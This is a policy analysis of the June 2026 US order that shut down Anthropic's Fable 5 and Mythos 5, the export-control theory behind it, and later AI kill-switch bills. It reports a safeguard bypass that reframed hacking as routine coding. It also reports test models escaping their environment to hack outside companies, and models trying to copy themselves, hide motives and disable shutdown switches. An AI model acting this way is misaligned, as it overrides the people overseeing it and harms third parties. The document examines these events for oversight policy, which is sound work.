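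Vague wording also encourages developers to block more than the state wants. Chinese censors have long tolerated some criticism, partly because it tells the leadership about local problems. A developer that faces punishment for answering too much, and cannot tell where the line is, may refuse requests for that criticism too. The models can usually recognise such criticism. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify requests instead of answering them, three of the four Chinese models together recognised 95.2% of the purely critical ones as posing no mobilisation risk.

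The public needs to see the working rules as well as the law. China's Measures are public, but users cannot see which topics a company has chosen to block. X announced its rules for Grok without listing the countries where the stricter one applied, at least in the statement DW quotes. A published list of blocked categories would let people debate the rules themselves, and companies could still hide the details of their classifiers from people trying to evade them.

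Outsiders can test political filters quite cheaply. Besides swapping country names, they can remove the political content from a request and see whether the model still refuses, as *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) does. They can also send the same prompts every week to catch unannounced changes. Filters against child abuse images are harder to test, because in many countries producing such an image is a crime, even for research. The European preamble leaves room for such testing where national law allows it, and regulators could do more of it themselves.

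Users who are wrongly refused also need somewhere to complain, and an accused company needs a court or other independent body that can overrule the official. American agencies must give their own staff a way to report biased output, but this does not help a member of the public who gets a needless refusal. Many users would not know they had grounds to complain. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the reason was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong, but a tourist would probably have assumed the service was broken.

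## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. By the night of Friday 12 June, Anthropic had switched both off for all its customers.

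### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic kept them running.

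Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg, which obtained the letter, reported that it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (reprinted in News Times, 2026). That evening Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and he logged the first error at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

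The shutdown came four hours and 38 minutes after the letter and about a day after Amazon's call. By comparison, NHTSA took a year and a half to go from its first inquiry into Tesla's power steering to a recall. The government was much slower to reverse its decision than to make it. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Fortune (2026)). On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after more than 18 days.

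### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The letter did not restrict American citizens, but to obey it and still serve them, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality. Opening an account with a hosted model takes little more than an email address, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a virtual private network easily disguises a user's location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would also have missed foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the order covered. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic had no time to start checking the documents of what it said were hundreds of millions of users.

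Business customers were a further problem because many build a model into their own software, where one account may send requests for staff of several nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might call the two models. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access, and some of them may have been best placed to fix the fault.

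Commerce could have issued a narrower order for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) shows that the letter of 26 June approved named organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check users' nationality. Anthropic already knew which organisations had Mythos 5, and Commerce could have asked for that list on 12 June. No such list existed for Fable 5, because anyone could sign up.

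The order was also poorly targeted. Anthropic already blocked access from China, so the users it lost were mostly Americans and people in friendly countries, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Some hostile users had probably evaded the block, and the shutdown stopped them too, but fixing the safeguards would also have stopped them. Even a perfect nationality check would not have prevented an American from passing the models' answers to someone abroad.

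### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave its side on X the next day. He said a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious, and that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in the talks about Fable 5.

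An unnamed official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and produced nothing new. The technique made a security task look like routine programming, so Fable 5 did work its safeguards would otherwise have blocked. The model found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same material to weaker models, many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5.

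Anthropic had also asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work on security at Microsoft, to review Amazon's report. She thought the behaviour was exactly what defenders need from a model. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals, some from Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter against the controls. They accepted that the models were very good at finding flaws, but "not uniquely good".

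The model tests come from the company with the most to lose, and Moussouris worked at its invitation, but the government has published no evidence against them. A more important weakness is that a test can't show how much better the strongest model is if even a small model passes it. According to the think tank CEPA, Amazon's researchers used code with flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and Anthropic called the flaws it saw relatively simple. The important question for national security was whether the same trick, used on harder code, would get something out of Fable 5 that no other public model could supply.

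Anthropic answers that its classifiers have a "safety margin". They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a bypass that gets slightly past them reaches only harmless or ambiguous work. The company set this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. That makes its reading plausible, but neither side has published a test of the June technique on harder code.

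The two accounts can both be true, although Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks they cannot (*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Anthropic may well have refused to withdraw the model, as Sacks claimed, because officials had offered it only verbal evidence, as Anthropic claimed. By Friday evening, however, the company had also seen a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

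In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing unit, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but Commerce has not published an assessment describing one.

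### The export-control theory

The United States controls exports of sensitive technology through the Export Administration Regulations, which Kessler's bureau enforces. The bureau can privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately and without public consultation, and the bureau has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This explains much of the speed of the June order.

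The letter then had to treat use of a model as an export. The regulations cover sending something abroad, but also a "deemed export", the release of technology or source code inside the United States to someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Under these rules, an engineer who shows a controlled design to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco has exported it to Canada.

The theory is weakest on whether a model's answer is a "release" of the model. The user sees the answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a patient engineer can partly reconstruct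 the source code from it.

Commerce could answer that a model is different because of distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Chinese developers have done this to American models, as Anthropic itself has often complained. But the user can still only run the model, and extracting its abilities this way is slow, much like reconstructing source code. The rules do not treat that possibility as a release.

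Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a different legal argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer that helps build such a tool could itself be an export. This would support requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole, including their use by a foreign student who wanted help with an essay.

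The letter's legal citations also fit the order poorly. One provision concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered every country. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better. The regulations exempt widely published software, which might have given Anthropic a defence. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. The government would have a stronger legal case if it controlled only the model weights, but that would affect a few of Anthropic's foreign staff and no ordinary users.

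No court has settled these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to annul the order and planned to request an injunction. One of its arguments was that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). Anthropic, which was then negotiating with Commerce and preparing to go public, was not a party.

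Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A government that can lift an order within weeks can usually avoid a judgment on it, but customers still bear their losses from the outage.

### The voluntary framework

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI ten days before the letter. It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to select those partners with the government. A draft had planned for 90 days, but industry leaders objected. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence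 Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5, but the company had already done much of what the framework would require. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified officials of the planned release several times and that they had not objected. American and British government testers had also examined the model's safeguards before launch. The order still came three days after the release.

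The R Street Institute calls the letter the very preclearance regime that the executive order disclaimed. The letter is formally compatible with the order, because the disclaimer applies only to its own section and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. In practice, the letter made the framework much less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the new path.

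Two days before the letter, Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers and which regulators can ground afterwards. He would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. A companion proposal from Anthropic would apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Companies that broke the rules would face fines linked to their worldwide revenue.

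| | Executive order, 2 June | Amodei's proposal, 10 June | Commerce letter, 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding on large developers | Binding on one company |
| Timing | Before release | Before release, with power to reverse it | Three days after release |
| Who assesses the model | The NSA's director, after classified tests | A qualified third party, then the government | Commerce, which has published no assessment |
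| Grounds for stopping it | None | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | National security, with no stated threshold |
| Protection for the company | Confidentiality for what it shares | Rules against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | None in the letter beyond the chance to apply for a licence |

The government's worry in June would fall within Amodei's first category. Amazon's report was a third-party assessment of sorts, though Amazon is both a competitor of Anthropic and an investor in it. The letter lacked a threshold, written reasons and a way to contest the finding. Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the trouble. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Warnings about Mythos surely made officials readier to act, but Amodei's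 support for a power with conditions did not imply support for using it without them.

### The filter that ended the dispute

Anthropic settled the matter by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, without retraining the main model. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. On a service this busy, even a small increase would send many more harmless requests to the weaker model.

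Moussouris had predicted this drawback. She thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The technique could in fact be blocked, at least in the form Amazon reported, but blocking it did hinder legitimate work.

Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Someone who tries the blocked technique may therefore get much the same answer from the older model. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic maintained, the filter removed almost no risk. The filter helps more if the government was right to worry about harder code, because Opus 4.8 is less capable at hacking.

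Lutnick's final letter tied the lifting of the controls to three promises. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic published its own, more detailed commitments:

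- The government gets early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that it can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports with them before publication.
- It sets up teams for joint research and gives the government computing power for tests.
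- It works with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but an order about two models ended with promises that cover models not yet built. Neither Lutnick's conditions, as Reuters reported them, nor Anthropic's list has an end date.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easy the technique is to find. The June bypass would probably score low for added ability and high for ease of discovery, since it needed only different wording. Its overall score would depend heavily on the weight given to each rating, which Anthropic has not yet settled. Had the scale existed in June, the two sides could have used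 the same criteria to argue about the bypass.

### The request to OpenAI

The administration soon approached OpenAI too. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to 20 partners the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI did not want this to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

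CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration had approved the release, saying "no such permission is required or granted". That is formally true, but OpenAI had waited for the government to finish its tests, and Lutnick had wanted every relevant agency to approve the model. Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026) reports that Altman later acknowledged the changes but did not describe them. Because OpenAI made them before the public launch, users had no earlier version for comparison and could not tell what the government had influenced.

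The GPT-5.6 case gives some support to the administration's claim that it acted on capability and was not singling out Anthropic. An official had told Axios in June that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and the government stepped in when a rival's model came close. Where that bar lies is less clear, because Commerce put no controls on GPT-5.5, which had done nearly as well as an earlier Mythos model in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Each model attempted a simulated multi-step cyberattack ten times. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos three times, a difference that could easily be chance.

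The government also made only a request to OpenAI, before launch, and left its existing products running, while its order to Anthropic removed a product people were already using. This may be because OpenAI had been working with officials on the release for weeks and accepted the limit. But Anthropic was also in litigation with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. One source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that this had not helped. Sacks insisted that the earlier disputes played no part. Without written criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted because of the models' capabilities, Anthropic's refusal or a grudge.

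### Did the shutdown prevent any harm?

Let *a* be the number of attacks that people would have carried out with the bypassed model during the 18 days it was offline. Let *x* be the extra damage per attack compared with what the same people could do with another model, and *d* the damage that defenders would have prevented with the two models in that time. The shutdown reduced harm overall if

*ax > d*

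Nobody has published an estimate of any of the three. Anthropic's tests suggest that *x* is close to zero for simple flaws, but they provide little evidence about difficult ones. The absence of any known attack doesn't help either, because we would expect it whether the shutdown had stopped an attack or nobody had planned one.

The harm to defenders is also uncertain. The Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release after an earlier Mythos model found them, so the tool is clearly useful. But by late May that model had helped disclose 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and developers had patched only 97. With that backlog, an 18-day pause in finding new flaws probably delayed few repairs. The pause would have done more harm in organisations that used the models to write patches.

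Fable 5 was available for more than three days before the shutdown, and anyone who used the technique during that time kept whatever it had found. Anthropic was well placed to check for such use, because it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. Searching those records for the technique would have given a first estimate of *a*, but neither Anthropic nor Commerce appears to have published one.

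## Kill-switch proposals for advanced AI

In June the Commerce Department used export rules to stop two AI models. Since then, members of Congress and California's governor have proposed laws designed specifically for stopping AI models, usually called kill-switch laws. Such a law can require a company to keep a working way to stop its model quickly, and can also let an official order the company to use it. Anthropic already had a way to do this in June and switched off both models within hours of the department's letter, so the dispute was only about the order.

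*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a kill switch as a way for an organisation to quickly shut down whatever it believes is contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have long had such systems. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who pictures one big switch that stops every machine in a factory and calls the AI version more of an aspiration. One switch is not enough for AI because many copies of a model may be running in several buildings, and an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks, also acts through networks and accounts that belong to other people.

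### Where a switch could go

CSET sorts possible switches into levels, from the hardware up to the software through which a model acts. Whoever has technical control at a level is its "intervention owner", and often this is not the company that built the model. A Brown University study, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, lists many of the parties who would have to act. Combining the two gives roughly this picture:

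| Level | What someone could switch off | Who can act | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One processor, or all of them if they need a regular signal to run | The data-centre operator, or whoever sends the signal | Little for one chip; every job on every chip if the signal stops |
| Data centre | Servers, or the building's electricity | The operator; the power company for the grid supply | The work of every other customer in the building |
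| Network | One internet address, or all of a site's connections | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the hosting company | Little for one address; the whole site's online services for all connections |
| Model service | One account, one capability or the whole model | The developer, or a company that hosts the model | Every product that uses the model, if the whole model goes |
| Agent software | The program that gives the model its tools, or the passwords it uses | The company running the agent, and the services it logs in to | Usually only that agent's work |

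The right level at which to intervene depends on the incident. If a criminal uses a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can close the account or a network carrier can block the address. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing is much harder to stop, because it may be using machines at several companies and passwords that nobody knows it has. Those companies might all have to act at once, and they may never have worked together.

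Feldgoise and colleagues think that an official needs to know four things before ordering a shutdown: where the incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can take that action, and how to check that it worked. In June, Commerce either skipped the second or got it wrong. Its letter led Anthropic to cut off everybody. The classifier that ended the dispute was a much narrower change to the same service, although Anthropic needed time to train it.

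Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. He thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far, but he considers stopping a system everywhere almost impossible. He also doubts that companies would use a kill switch, because shutting down a model costs money and helps competitors. Their possible reluctance is probably the best argument for letting a government give the order.

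Nitzberg suggests building the switch into data-centre chips. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. An official could stop a runaway system on these chips without finding it, by withholding the message. But if 99.999% of messages arrived, a site with 100,000 chips would still lose one chip a minute on average. Engineers could let a chip miss several messages in a row before it stopped, which would deal with random losses but not with a failure of the sender. Anyone who took control of the sender could also stop every chip at once.

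### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The text published by Lieu's office, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the main powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

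The bill applies to a company that runs a "covered technology", offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current US cloud prices. Systems that an organisation offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

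Whether a model meets the computing threshold depends on cloud prices. A model that took 60 million chip-hours to develop would cost $150 million at $2.50 an hour, so the bill would cover it. If prices halved, an identical model would cost $75 million and fall outside. The revenue threshold requires $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year, and that phrase is ambiguous. If it means the individual model, every new model is exempt until at least the following January, because it earned nothing the year before. If it means the company's large models as a group, that exemption disappears. The Secretary could settle the point, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

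Also within 90 days, the department must require covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing any output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The power to suspend accounts covers much more than catastrophes. A company must be able to suspend anyone whom it or the Secretary identifies as a risk, and the risk can be a breach of the law or merely of the company's terms of service. The bill requires only that companies have this ability, so a company would not have to suspend everyone the Secretary named.

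The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. Companies could slow the model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. OpenAI reverted to an earlier version when GPT-4o began flattering its users, while ChatGPT stayed available. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the act would "establish a graduated response framework". The bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider one, so a Secretary who decided against it would still comply. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a model would come out up to 90 days after the binding rule, so companies might have to build the switch before seeing them.

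### What would trigger an order

The Secretary may order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
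- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The definitions address a real concern, since Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. But the triggers differ greatly in scale. Unintended conduct that causes $99 million in damage does not count under the second definition, while a coding agent that edits a permissions file without authorisation could count under the fourth, even if it harms nobody. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which should keep the Secretary from shutting down a whole model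 over a permissions file. The low trigger still gives the department a legal basis to intervene in events that are probably quite common.

A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and its own records of what the system did, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm compliance to the Secretary. CISA then checks by audit or inspection. The Secretary must also report the determination and the order to Congress, with no deadline. Customers and legislators would learn more than they did in June, when the government gave no detailed public reasons.

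The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not pause the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company that used all 48 hours could wait a week with its model switched off. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order, and it does not have to petition the Secretary first. Only the company that received the order can use this route, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would have to find another. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for when the Secretary must lift it.

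A company that defies an emergency order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The department must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty. A company just over the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its models, so a daily fine of $20 million would be ruinous. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, and paying the fine could cost it less than switching off its main product. The Attorney General can also go to court to enforce the act, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

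The duty to keep the switch working has a gap, because a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as one if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore face no penalty if it repaired the switch in that time. The bill does not require regular drills that would find defects earlier, although the department could perhaps add that requirement by rule.

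### The June order and the July incident

The sponsors cite two events as reasons for the bill and say it addresses the problems behind both. In the June shutdown, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking abilities got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

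The bill's definitions do not fit what happened in June well. Someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model did what the person asked. As far as anyone knows, nobody died or lost $100 million, and neither model hid anything from a monitor or resisted a shutdown. A lawyer could argue that writing code to exploit a flaw was a goal that Anthropic never intended, but by that argument, every successful attempt to trick a chatbot would be a loss of control. The sponsors describe the bill as covering models with "insufficient guardrails", but weak safeguards are not a covered incident.

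The July incident looks much more like the event the bill was meant for, but an exclusion may leave it out. An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI models were being tested at the time. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an environment is no longer controlled once the models have escaped it. That is a decent argument, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the company would say that the evaluation was still running.

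Which companies the bill covers is a further difficulty. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI had combined GPT-5.6 Sol with a more capable, unreleased model. On a narrow reading, the bill would not cover a model that no outsider can use, because it brings in no revenue and is not offered to third parties.

The mismatch may be due to timing, since the published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose, because researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a company that had to report each instance might run fewer tests. But by 6 August, models from both Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during security testing, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Lieu cited these hacks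 as a reason to pass the bill quickly. Congress could fix the problem by limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside systems whose owners have agreed to the testing.

### Rival proposals and the European power

The Senate bill is John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, apparently S. 5417. In September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent to advance it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection can stop a bill under that procedure, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, so the Senate did not vote on the merits. Paul cited the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, as Bolt (2026) reports approvingly in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. In the House, Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has introduced another kill-switch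 bill.

H.R. 9917 was still in committee in mid-September. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Newer federal proposals are less specific. On 19 November Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security and penalise near misses. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that nobody has specified what evidence would show a "serious and immediate danger". The criticism is fair, but detailed triggers can be too narrow. Those in H.R. 9917 may not have covered either of the incidents the bill cites. The SAFE AI Act's phrase could have covered the July incident and perhaps the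 June one, but only by leaving the judgement to the official who wanted the shutdown.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024. He reversed himself on 18 September 2026 with an executive order that asked two state agencies to report by 16 November on how to require one. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm over AI, including the summer's hacking incidents. The order did not itself create a power to shut down AI systems. Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise on it, and *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a shutoff requirement among the proposals under consideration.

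The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Large developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, which H.R. 9917 does not require. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the present 15 days, the same period that the federal bill allows. In July, a 15-day delay would have left other possible victims uninformed for a long time.

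California wants independent auditors to check the companies' work. Rif Saurous, of the auditing nonprofit METR, told the state senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The recommendations suggest that state officials might assign the auditors instead. That would help, because auditors should not lose work for reporting a faulty switch.

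The European Union already has a related power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company beforehand, so the process suits a dispute about a risky product better than an emergency. A company could also comply by cutting off European users, which would not stop an out-of-control agent running on a server outside the EU.

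| Proposal or law | Who could order a stop | When | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Introduced 23 July; in committee in mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Federal government | In an emergency | One senator blocked fast passage in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
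| California recommendations | State officials | Emergency in which the company refuses to act | No law yet; legislators return on 7 December |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | When the Commission judges it necessary and appropriate | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August |

California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". A state order could have effects far outside California, because several of the largest AI companies are based there and a company that shut a model down for the state would probably shut it down for everyone. Congress could limit or override such a law, though the SAFE AI Act's sponsors intend it as a minimum that states may exceed.

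### Cutting the power

If a company cannot or will not stop its model, the last resort is to cut the electricity. Colgan and colleagues at Brown found in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. They place it after detection, voluntary disconnection, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre and compelled disconnection from the internet, because it is the costliest and least precise response.

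To shut down a runaway AI system, officials would first have to find the data centre running it. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the system could be in smaller, more numerous and less visible sites than the giant ones where companies train models. Officials would then need legal authority to order a shutdown, and it is unclear who has it. If the firms refused, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Even a lawful order to the power company might not work, since on two recent occasions data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

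Cutting the internet connection is no easier, because officials would have to reach every carrier that serves the site, and missing one would leave the site connected. The legal powers to do this are untested or were written for other purposes.

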